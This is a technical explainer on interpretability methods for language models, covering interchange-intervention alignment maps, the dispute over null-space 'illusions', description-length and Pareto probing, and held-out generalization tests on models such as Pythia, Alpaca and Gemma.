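Their last example shows that testing on unfamiliar vocabulary isn't enough to expose a parasite. They gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic, food or entertainment, determine whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, a swap between topics made the target label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

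### The earlier dispute over dormant pathways

The idea that a linear intervention can create its own pathway goes back to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their toy network copies its input $x$ to its output through three neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal from input to output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third neuron also gives 5, so we can't distinguish the two directions by their outputs.

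The same geometry is common in transformers. Each layer contains an MLP, which expands the activation at a word position into many neurons and then compresses the result. In GPT-2 Small, it compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the null space. Neuron activations can still vary along them with the input, so they are a good source of disconnected directions.

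Makelov and colleagues looked for a false variable in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the two-name task that Sutter and colleagues later used with Pythia. Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer, then tested both on new names and sentence templates. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the log odds of the correct name over the other name. Above 100%, the log odds favor the other name on average.

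| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part outside the null space | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues defined its null space using only the three attention heads that matter most for the task. In the MLP, the effect mostly disappears without the null-space part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the model's original preference. After replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which suggests that the search can succeed even if the MLP has learned nothing about names.

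Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that inputs naturally produce variation that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well include some of it. To show this, they applied the null-space test to the toy network's third neuron, which everybody agrees carries the signal. When they removed its null-space part, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct answer.

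This calculation depends on a detail. Removing the null-space part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues used it at its reduced length. They note that the original code rescales it to length 1 and expect this to strengthen their objection, but in the toy network it has the opposite effect:

| Direction | Output with the whole direction | Null-space part removed | Null-space part removed, then rescaled |
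|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between the first two neurons | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass after rescaling, because only one line in the toy network's activation space affects the output and both directions reduce to it. Without rescaling, the correct direction does worse than the supposedly illusory one. Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails to identify the correct direction in this network, though not quite for the reason they give. The test won't necessarily fail in GPT-2, where many directions affect the output and the same test clearly separated the MLP from the residual stream.

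They also question the evidence from GPT-2, where the direction in the MLP changed the model's chosen name in only 4.2% of swaps. They regard this as a failure to find anything, and point out that a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the preference in log odds without changing the answer. This is correct, but the model's actual preference is far stronger, at roughly 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of it in log odds leaves about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one answer, and three effects of this size would be enough to reverse it. The direction is a poor candidate for the variable, but it has a substantial effect that the whole MLP activation lacks.

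Another objection concerns an experiment on factual knowledge. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to return the source's answer, and that a proper search would train on many facts and test on others. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as evidence about careful uses of distributed alignment search, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences were new.

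### Activations outside the normal range

In the toy network, ordinary activations always have the form $(x, 0, x)$. The halfway swap produces (3, 2, 1), and swapping the third neuron, which is the correct variable, produces (1, 0, 5). No input can produce either of these, so a rule against abnormal activations would reject the correct variable along with the halfway swap.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that the problem is widespread. Swapping individual coordinates between enough pairs of inputs will eventually produce activations outside the normal range, unless the ordinary activations fill a box aligned with those coordinates. The paper also found that three common intervention methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, produced abnormal activations. It calls a departure harmless if it changes nothing that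 matters to the researcher's claim, for example because later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway.

One of its examples is a small network that chooses class A when the sum of three units is above zero. Ordinary class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation makes the network choose A. In one of the two cases, though, the whole score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, so the network produces the right output through a unit it never otherwise uses.

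Parasites can leave the normal range less visibly. In the agreement task, the plural end of the steering direction may be where activations for sentences about "men" and "women" normally lie. As Sutter and colleagues point out, an altered activation can fall in a region that the network reaches in ordinary runs, but only on other inputs.

Comparing altered activations with a narrower set of ordinary ones might still detect a parasite. The paper on divergent representations trains the map with a penalty on the distance between each altered activation and the average ordinary activation with the same variable values. On the price task that Wu and colleagues used with Alpaca, a small penalty made the altered activations more like ordinary ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, maps trained with the penalty alone also transferred better to a new set of classes.

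The penalty and the behavioural target should largely agree for a real variable but conflict for a parasite. When the nonsense algorithm gives a masculine sentence the value "feminine", for example, the penalty pulls its activation towards those of ordinary sentences with feminine subjects. Those sentences have singular verbs, but the target requires a plural one. If IIA stays high only when the penalty is weak, that would be a warning sign of a parasite.

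### Evidence and the meaning of "faithful"

Makelov et al. and Wu et al. largely agree on the measurements. In their replication, Wu et al. found an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original 4.2% and 74.8%. The two groups disagree about whether a large shift in log odds matters when the answer rarely changes. More experiments could help answer that question, for example by combining several such directions to see whether the answer flips.

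The toy network raises a different disagreement. One can describe it as having a disconnected neuron and a dormant one or, after a rotation, as having two active copies of the input that cancel out. Both descriptions are mathematically correct. Wu and colleagues accept that a network can have several valid high-level descriptions, and they treat perfect IIA as showing that an algorithm is faithful under the interventions tested. Makelov and colleagues want an explanation of the pathway that normally produces the answer. They admit they have no definition of the true explanation and argue from plausibility instead. They doubt the cancelling-copies description because it implies that such copies exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, even one with random weights.

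Sutter and colleagues avoid the argument over null spaces. Their discriminative direction may encode something the network uses elsewhere, as it does with gender, and the result is unfaithful because it links that direction to an unrelated output. They concede that "unrelated" is hard to define, but offer two conditions, either of which they think is generally sufficient: the two properties have no causal connection in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary on the steering direction.

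Gender and verb number meet the data condition, so we can call that variable false without looking inside the network. Carrying and adding 10 don't meet it, because arithmetic connects them. The case against the carry-one map therefore depends on the sweep, the deletion test and the other nine rules, and better experiments could still overturn it.

The purpose of an intervention also matters. Makelov and colleagues studied ROME, a method that edits a fact in a language model by changing one weight matrix. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate its edits by intervening on a single direction, and the effect almost vanished when they removed the null-space part of that direction. They don't regard this as a fault in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

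## How can a map's complexity be charged against its accuracy?

A rotation couldn't control Llama's addition through the carry, but a slightly freer linear map could. The freer map has three more parameters than the rotation, which has over eight million. The two maps are almost equally complex by parameter count, so any serious penalty for complexity needs a better measure.

### What a parameter count misses

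Llama 3.1 8B represents each word position with 4,096 numbers. Specifying a single direction in that space takes 4,096 numbers, and specifying a full rotation takes a matrix with 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. The matrix's rows must have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other, which leaves 8,386,560 degrees of freedom.

For a RevNet, the count depends on its depth and width. Suppose that each of the small networks $F$ and $G$ has one hidden layer of $w$ units. A map with $L$ layers on an activation of $d$ numbers then stores

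$$L\,(2dw + 2w + d)$$

parameters. With eight layers and 64 hidden units, that is 4,228,096, or about half of the rotation's degrees of freedom. Yet the RevNet can bend the activation space and the rotation can't.

Even a rotation's degrees of freedom overstate what it can do in a swap experiment. Swapping $k$ coordinates through a rotation gives $h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$, where $P$ projects onto the subspace that those coordinates span. Rotating the swapped coordinates among themselves, or the remaining ones among themselves, doesn't change $P$, so only $k(d-k)$ degrees of freedom affect the swap. An arbitrary invertible matrix has $2k(d-k)$ that do, because the intervention can read from one subspace and write to another.

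| Map on 4,096 numbers | Coordinates swapped | Numbers stored | Freedom that affects the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1 | 4,096 | 4,095 |
| Rotation | 1 | 16,777,216 | 4,095 |
| Invertible matrix | 1 | 16,777,216 | 8,190 |
| Rotation | 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 4,194,304 |
| Invertible matrix | 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 8,388,608 |
| RevNet, 8 layers of width 64 | any | 4,228,096 | at most 4,228,096 |

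The first two rows describe the same set of interventions, although one stores 4,096 times as many numbers. The carry-one result is also easier to understand from the last column. The three parameters Sutter and colleagues added to the rotation let it match any invertible matrix in one-coordinate swaps, which doubled the useful freedom from 4,095 to 8,190.

None of these counts shows what training will produce. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) distinguish a model family's capacity, which is what it could represent with some setting of its weights, from its bias, which is what training tends to reach. They also distinguish the family from the particular model that training produces.

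Sometimes a map's capacity is enough to explain its accuracy. By the formula above, a ten-layer RevNet of width 16 on the 16-neuron equality network has 5,600 parameters. At 32 bits each, they hold about 179,000 bits, which is plenty to memorize 1,000 yes-or-no labels but far too few for 1,280,000 unrelated ones. This is consistent with the first-object experiment, where the map could fit the small training set but not the large one. But capacity can't explain why one of the Pythia searches suddenly succeeded after 6,000 training steps, since the map's parameter count hadn't changed.

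### The number of swapped coordinates

Researchers also choose how many coordinates to give each variable, which sets a second complexity budget. Swapping no coordinates leaves the base run unchanged, and swapping all of them copies the whole source activation. For a rotation, choosing a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional activation involves $k(d-k)$ degrees of freedom, which is greatest at $k = d/2$.

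The 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 1,024 numbers per position. Sutter and colleagues used a linear map that swapped half of them, 512, and had 262,144 useful degrees of freedom. A one-coordinate swap in the same layer has 1,023. Studies describe both swaps as "linear", and a comparison between studies that ignores this difference is of little use.

A yes-or-no variable could fit in one coordinate, so it is useful to repeat a search with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more coordinates and report where IIA stops rising. Needing more than one coordinate doesn't rule a variable out. Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that language models have some linear features that no single direction can capture.

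For non-linear maps, this budget is a weak constraint in principle, because a single real number can encode an entire activation. The proof of the general theorem relies on this fact. In practice, the budget still constrains the map somewhat. Using one-layer RevNets on the trained equality network, Sutter and colleagues found that average IIA rose with both the width of the map and the number of coordinates per variable. At their largest setting, two variables with eight coordinates each used all 16 coordinates, leaving none for the rest of the activation.

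### Paying for a probe in bits

Expressing errors and complexity in the same unit would help. Voita and Titov (2020) do this for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Minimum description length is the principle that the best account of some data is the one that lets the data be conveyed in the shortest message, counting any part of the message that describes the account itself.

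In their setup, Alice has a set of activations with their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.15 bits when $p$ is 90%, and 6.6 bits when the model is confidently wrong and $p$ is only 1%.

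If only Alice has the trained model, she has to send it too, and its bits count toward the total. Sending each weight as a 32-bit number makes the message far too long. A single direction with 4,096 entries would take 131,072 bits, while 1,000 yes-or-no labels take only 1,000 bits without any model. Voita and Titov use two better codes. The variational code replaces each weight with a distribution over plausible values. It adds more bits the further that distribution is from a prior, a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, so weights that needn't be precise take few bits.

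The online code avoids sending weights altogether:

1. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure.
2. Alice divides the labels into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$ and sends the first block without a model, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ possible labels.
3. Both train the same model on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block.
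4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they continue until Bob has everything.

The total, called the online codelength, is

$$L^{\text{online}} = |B_1|\,\log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j \in B_i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that a model trained on every block before $B_i$ gives to the correct label $y_j$ for activation $x_j$. A model that learns the rule from a few examples makes cheap predictions for most of the data. One that has to memorize goes on paying. The weights never appear in the formula, but Voita and Titov recover a cost for them by subtracting the fully trained model's remaining error, in bits, from the online codelength.

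Their blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on of the dataset, roughly doubling up to 100%. This requires training ten models, but the models' training sets add up to about one full dataset, so the extra computation is modest if each model makes the same number of passes over its training set.

They tested the method on part-of-speech tagging and on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using the language model ELMo:

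| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Codelength, real (kilobits) | Codelength, control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels take nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at that layer. Accuracy ranked the two tasks incorrectly in eight of them, while codelength ranked them correctly in all ten. The variational code also removes units that would take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real labels at layer 1, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

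Codelength also separated trained networks from random ones. Voita and Titov replaced every weight above ELMo's word embeddings with random values and tried to label phrases by type, such as noun phrase. Accuracy at layer 1 fell from 86.4% to 77.6%, while online codelength almost doubled, from 570 to 1,081 kilobits.

### A codelength for interventions

The same accounting can be applied to alignment maps, though this is a proposal and not an established method. A loose precedent comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers maps that group a program's possible histories into a smaller set of states. It penalizes each map by the length of the shortest computer program that implements it, and weighs this penalty against the errors that the grouping causes.

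For interventions, the labels are the algorithm's counterfactual outputs $y^*$, and the predictor is the frozen network with its map. Alice and Bob both have the network and all the pairs of base and source inputs. If they divide the pairs into blocks in the same way, the codelength is

$$L = |B_1|\,\log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j \in B_i} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\phi_{i-1}}(y^*_j \mid x_{b,j},\, x_{s,j})}$$

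where $\phi_{i-1}$ is the map after training on every block before $B_i$. The inner sum is the loss that distributed alignment search already computes, in bits, on the next block of pairs before the map has trained on them.

Bob mustn't have the algorithm, or he could work out every label without being sent any. So $L$ measures how many examples this class of map needs, on this network, before it can predict the rest, not how complicated the labels are in any absolute sense.

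Suppose two networks have the same architecture and the labels are 1,000 true-or-false outcomes. After training on all of them, the map for each network reaches 100% IIA on new pairs. All of the figures here are invented:

| Outcomes | Map trained on | Network A, bits | Network B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | nothing | 50 | 50 |
| 51–100 | first 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 50 | 95 |
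| 201–500 | first 200 | 75 | 270 |
| 501–1,000 | first 500 | 35 | 235 |
| **Total** | | **250** | **700** |

Sending the outcomes without a model would take 1,000 bits. After 200 examples, the map on network A has mostly learned the rule, while the map on B is still close to guessing. By the last block, each outcome takes 0.07 bits to send with A's map and 0.47 with B's. If each final map leaves 10 bits of error over the 1,000 outcomes, the map itself accounts for 240 bits on A and 690 on B. IIA at the end of training would be the same for both.

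A short code is more informative than a long one. Bob could decode the 250-bit message, so the network and map together must contain a regularity that a learner can pick up quickly. The 700-bit message might be long only because of poor training, for example if the researcher stopped the search on a plateau.

Two details could distort the comparison. First, $K$ is the vocabulary size in a language model, and an untrained model has to learn to produce names at all before it can choose the right one. Rescaling the probabilities so that the two candidate names sum to 1 removes the bits this adds to the codelength. Second, many swaps shouldn't change the output. A trained network gets those pairs right almost without help, which shortens its code whether or not it has the variable. Since codelength is a sum over pairs, researchers can total the bits separately for pairs whose output must change.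 They should still train on both kinds of pairs, because otherwise a map with two possible outputs could succeed by reversing every answer.

Researchers can then compare all the controls in the same unit. Suppose network A is a trained network, B is its untrained copy, and a control task with equally balanced labels gives these codelengths, again invented:

| | Real task | Control task | Difference |
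|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 250 bits | 640 bits | 390 bits |
| Untrained network | 700 bits | 720 bits | 20 bits |

The bottom row shows that the two rules are about equally hard to learn from an untrained network, so the control isn't just a harder rule. Using the trained network instead reduces the bits needed by 450 for the real rule and by only 80 for the control. This is evidence that training produced something specific to the real task, though it could have produced the components of the variable rather than the variable itself.

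If the untrained network had needed 700 bits for the real task and 950 for the control, most of the trained network's 390-bit difference would have been uninformative. Control codelengths also vary with the representation, as control accuracies do. In Voita and Titov's table, encoding the same random tags took 302 kilobits with one layer of ELMo and 717 with another.

It matters that these bits come from predictions made under intervention. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations and deliberately broken ones. Some measures, including a version of minimum description length, penalize an explanation for its complexity but check it only against ordinary behaviour, and none of these reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones. The only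 measures that did were based on interventions and also tested the parts of the system that the explanation left out.

### Showing the whole trade-off

There is an argument that simplicity shouldn't matter at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that computing something from data can't add information about anything else. A network computes its activations $R$ from a sentence $S$, so for any label $T$

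$$I(T; R) \le I(T; S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If every sentence gives different activations, nothing gets lost either, and the two sides are equal. A perfect probe would then recover exactly as much from the activations as from the raw text. On this view, a simple probe merely underestimates the information present, so researchers should always use the most accurate one. The question of whether a probe found the structure or learned the task is, they write, "a false dichotomy".

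The mathematics is right, and it applies even more strongly to interventions. The algorithm's output depends only on the base and source inputs. If the layer is injective, the two activations determine that output completely, whether or not the network is trained, so there is no difference in information to measure. All of the 250 or 700 bits in the example therefore come from the difficulty of learning a rule from limited data. This seems a good reason to penalize complexity, since the accuracy of a map with unlimited complexity reveals nothing about the network. Pimentel and Valvoda's team reach a similar conclusion when they call for a more formal definition of how easily one can extract information.

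*Pareto Probing* shows that simplicity alone is no better a criterion. If we rank representations only by how simple a probe can be and still succeed, the best one for tagging parts of speech is a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single one marking which word it is. A dictionary that looks up each word's label in the training data gets 86% of English tags right, and the simplest probes can't use much beyond the word's identity.

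Pimentel and colleagues therefore train many probes of different complexity and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the line through the optimal probes is the Pareto frontier. For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. To compare architectures, they shuffle the labels and measure how many each architecture can memorize. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffle labels across individual occurrences of words, so the same word can have different labels, and they score the probe on its training data.

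They summarize a frontier by the area beneath it, the Pareto hypervolume, but recommend always showing the curve as well. Results on easy tasks were odd, with representations that ignore context beating BERT at tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity. On a harder task, working out the full grammatical structure of English sentences, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57, against 0.40 for the context-free fastText vectors and 0.39 for random ones. In Marathi, though, BERT was slightly behind fastText on this task, with 0.25 against 0.27.

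An intervention study could draw the same plot, with IIA on new pairs as the accuracy and separate curves for the trained and untrained networks. For linear maps, the number of swapped coordinates, which is the rank of the matrix $P$, is a natural measure of complexity. To compare different classes of maps, one could use the share of shuffled counterfactual labels that a map can memorize. Researchers should measure this share on one fixed network, because a map memorizes more easily when the activations are further apart.

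The Pythia searches with maps of different depths already provide rough curves of accuracy against map complexity. For the 410-million-parameter model, the trained and untrained curves would be far apart for linear maps and meet at 100% accuracy for the deepest RevNet. A study that used only the deepest map would therefore miss the difference between the two networks.

### Is there a fair exchange rate?

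Sutter and colleagues argue that without the assumption of linear representations there is "no principled way" to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They note that probing researchers proposed control tasks, Pareto curves and description length for the same problem without settling it. They recommend deciding case by case.

Codelength appears to answer them, because it counts one bit used to describe the map the same as one bit of error. But the number of bits needed to describe the map depends on the prior, and Pimentel and colleagues point out that one can always choose a prior that favours a particular probe. In the online code, the prior is implicit in the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure. A RevNet whose initial weights already compare the first two objects would need almost no bits to learn left equality. Defining complexity by the shortest program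 has the same problem, because the program's length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily exceed the 450 bits that separate networks A and B.

This problem has arisen in practice. Voita and Titov found that their two codes mostly agreed but gave opposite results for ELMo's second layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was longer for the random network (65 kilobits against 55).

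A partial reply is that the controls compare networks, not maps. If the same RevNet starts from the same weights on a trained and an untrained network, any initial bias toward equality shortens both codes. The bias won't cancel exactly, since some initial weights may suit one network's activations better. Repeating the comparison with a few different initializations and architectures would show how much it matters.

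The rate at which complexity is penalized often doesn't affect how the networks rank. Suppose a linear map has a complexity of 1 and a RevNet a complexity of 5, in arbitrary units. On the trained network they reach an IIA of 0.95 and 1.00, and on the untrained one 0.55 and 1.00. Let each network's score be the highest value of IIA minus $\lambda$ times complexity that either map achieves. If $\lambda$ is below 0.0125, the RevNet is the better choice for both networks and they tie. Above 0.0125, the trained network wins, with a lead that grows until $\lambda$ reaches 0.1125 and then stays at 0.40. Readers who agree that complexity should be penalized can therefore conclude that the trained network is at least as easy to align, even if they disagree about $\lambda$.

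When two models' curves of accuracy against map complexity cross, the penalty on complexity decides which model ranks higher. With a non-linear map, the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter Pythia models scored lower than their untrained copies. If a linear map reversed that ranking, an honest report would have to give the range of penalties over which each conclusion holds.

How heavily to penalize a map's complexity may also depend on what the explanation is for. Geiger and colleagues tie the choice of permitted maps to the role that representations should play in an explanation. They note that neuroscientists disagree even about linear maps from brain activity to model features, which some consider too permissive and others needlessly restrictive. Someone who only wants to steer a network has little reason to penalize complexity, but someone who wants to predict its behaviour on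 untried inputs does have a reason. For prediction, the weight that the online code gives to complexity relative to accuracy is less arbitrary than it looks, because after the first block every bit penalizes a prediction about a pair that the map hadn't yet trained on.

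## Does the map work on counterfactuals and combinations it never saw?

The pairs in an online code are new to the map when it predicts them, but they come from the same pool as its training data. A map can therefore predict them well by learning facts about that pool, such as which names occur in it. Held-out counterfactuals guard against this by using base and source pairs whose inputs, values or templates the researcher kept out of training.

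### What each test rules out

The easiest test uses new pairs of inputs that each appeared in training. A thousand inputs make a million ordered pairs, so a researcher can train on half and test on the rest. The map in the proof of Sutter and colleagues' general theorem would fail this test, because it needs a separate entry for every pair. But the map we built by hand for the four-input network needs only one entry for each combination of an input and a value of the variable. With a thousand inputs and a true-or-false variable, that is 2,000 entries, and half of the pairs would almost certainly cover them all.

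Testing on new inputs can rule out that the map memorized whole inputs, but it may still have memorized their parts. A harder test uses values the map never saw in training. If the variable is a country, the researcher can leave some countries out of training. A true-or-false variable has too few values to leave any out, so the researcher leaves out values of the things it depends on, such as names or prices. New templates and instructions test whether the map still works when the wording around those values changes, or when the network must answer in different words. After training on interventions that change one variable, the researcher can also test interventions that change several at once.

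| Test | What is new | What a pass rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs | The combination of base and source | A list of pairs | A list of inputs |
| New inputs | The whole sentence | A list of inputs | A list of names or numbers |
| New values | The names, numbers or countries | A list of names or numbers | A rule tied to one wording |
| New templates or instructions | The wording or the answer words | A rule tied to one wording | A general rule that the map computes |
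| Joint interventions | Two variables changing at once | A rule that handles only one change | A general rule for each variable |

The order is only rough, because a map can work on new templates and still fail on new names. The strictest version combines several changes, such as new names in new templates.

### Names absent from training

The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models came from a test of the second kind. Sutter and colleagues made sure that no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same names appeared in both. They then repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with two separate sets of names:

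| Network and map | Same names in training and test | Different names |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, non-linear map | Perfect | No alignment found |
| Trained, non-linear map | Perfect | Perfect |
| Trained, linear map | Close to perfect | Reasonably high |

Sutter and colleagues write in their main discussion that the map fails to generalize to new names, but their appendix shows that this is true only of the untrained network. The result is far more useful as a contrast between the two networks than as a general weakness of flexible maps. Testing the map on new names restores the gap between the trained and untrained networks without any limit on the map's complexity.

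This is probably because an untrained model gives each name an arbitrary vector, whereas a trained model handles names uniformly, so a rule learned from some names also works for the others.

That uniform treatment might be enough to explain the trained model's score even if the model had no variable for which name is repeated. The map could compare the names itself and then use the model's general ability to output a name from the sentence. A control task with separate names would test this. The researcher could train a map to make an irrelevant fact, such as whether the sentence is set in a bar or a school, determine which of the two names the model outputs. If that map also worked on new names, the trained model's success on the real task would be weak evidence that it has a repeated-name variable.

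### Changed prompts in Alpaca

In 2023, Wu and colleagues ran a broader set of tests, using rotations on Alpaca's price task. In one, they trained a new map for the lower-price check on prompts that all gave a price range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then tested it on prompts that gave 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. In the others, they used the map for the algorithm with both checks, and either put one of 20 irrelevant passages before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

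| Prompts | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, lower-price check | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Main experiment, both checks | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Range used in training | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New range | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant passage added | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New answer words | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The new price range helps reveal whether the map only detects if an amount is above 5.49, which could be enough to score well on the single range used in training. Such a map would treat 1.00 and 4.00 alike, but the new range's lower price falls between them. If amounts are spread evenly from 0 to 9.99, about 15% of swaps pair an amount below that lower price with one between it and 5.49, and the algorithm's answer changes in all of them. The map would therefore score about 0.85 at best, well short of the 0.95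 that Wu and colleagues found.

The best IIA is the highest over all layers and word positions, so two equal scores could come from different places in the network. The correlations in the last column make this less likely, since they compare the whole pattern of scores with that of the main experiment. The correlation is lowest for the new answer words, at 0.87. Leaving out the top three layers at the last position, where Alpaca seems to combine its decision with the words for expressing it, raises it to 0.92.

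Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly, and the best IIA was 0.71. The baseline for this score is the IIA from leaving the activation alone. Because Alpaca gives the wrong one of two possible answers on these prompts, leaving the activation alone succeeds exactly when the swap should reverse the correct answer. If that happens about half the time, the baseline is about 0.5. The score of 0.71 is then well above it, and the map still captures something useful on prompts where Alpaca fails.

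The untrained LLaMA scores 0% on these tests, but it would score about the same with no intervention because it hardly ever answers "yes" or "no" by itself. The contrast with Alpaca is still good evidence against a memorized map, but only for rotations. Wu and colleagues took all replacement values from a single source, so they did not test joint interventions from two sources.

More recent work shows why it helps to change the base and the source separately. Muratore and Mathis trained linear maps on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 2B, where the variable is the position of the correct option. When both prompts used lowercase letters as labels, every trained map scored 100%. When only the source used digits, the answer moved to the source's position in 92.4–95.8% of pairs. When the base used digits, it moved there in only 45.3–49.3% of pairs, although the model answers 95.0% of digit-labelled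 questions correctly.

The map can therefore read the position from a digit-labelled question but often can't change the answer to one. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the subspace stores the position independently of the labels, but that the model doesn't rely on the subspace alone when the labels are digits. On this reading, the failure occurs because the network handles digit-labelled prompts differently, not because the map is wrong. Averaging over all the combinations would have hidden this failure.

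### Setting two variables at once

In the algorithm with both equality variables, the output depends on left and right equality whatever combination of values we give them. Later formal work following *Causal Abstraction* includes such combinations in its definitions. For example, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) requires agreement for every choice of separate groups of variables, each with its own source. Ten variables have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and swapping one variable at a time covers only ten of them.

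The pencil-and-paper network from the start gives an example of a pass. The base input is 0, 0, 0, 0, so both pairs match and the output is true. One source, 1, 0, 0, 0, has an unequal left pair, and the other, 0, 0, 1, 0, has an unequal right pair. Either swap alone makes the output false. Making both swaps gives the activation (1, 0, 1, 0), with a score of −1.98, so the output is true again, as the algorithm requires.

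A false map can pass every test that swaps one equality value and still fail when both are swapped. For example, the map could keep a copy of the base's two equality values in coordinates that the intervention never swaps. Its inverse could then compare the swapped coordinates with the copy and reverse the base's answer if either value differs.

| Left equality changes | Right equality changes | Answer the algorithm requires | Answer with this map |
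|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Same as the base | Same as the base |
| Yes | No | Reversed | Reversed |
| No | Yes | Reversed | Reversed |
| Yes | Yes | Same as the base | Reversed |

No single swap falls in the last row, so the map scores 100% on single swaps. If each equality holds half the time and the three inputs are independent, each row makes up a quarter of the joint swaps. The map then scores 0% on the last row but 75% on joint swaps overall, which could be mistaken for a slightly noisy success.

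A composition test on this task would go as follows:

1. Train the map on swaps of left equality alone and right equality alone, in equal numbers.
2. For each test, draw a base and two sources independently. Take left equality from the first source and right equality from the second.
3. Require the output "true" if the two values are the same and "false" otherwise.
4. Report IIA separately for each row of the table, and repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network.

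Sutter and colleagues' results on this task can't replace such a test, because a third of their training swaps were joint. The test excludes a map that has learned how to respond to one change without learning how the variables combine. The last step is still necessary because a pass doesn't prove that the network has the variables. If the inverse map reversed the answer once for each mismatch, two mismatches would cancel out and all four rows would be right, even though the map was still making every comparison.

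### Undoing a swap

Another apparent test is to swap the source's value in, swap the base's value back, and check that the original output returns. At a single layer this always succeeds. After the first swap, the mapped activation is

$$\phi(h') = m \odot \phi(h_s) + (1-m) \odot \phi(h_b)$$

The second swap keeps the coordinates outside $m$ and replaces those inside it with the base's:

$$\phi(h'') = m \odot \phi(h_b) + (1-m) \odot \phi(h') = \phi(h_b)$$

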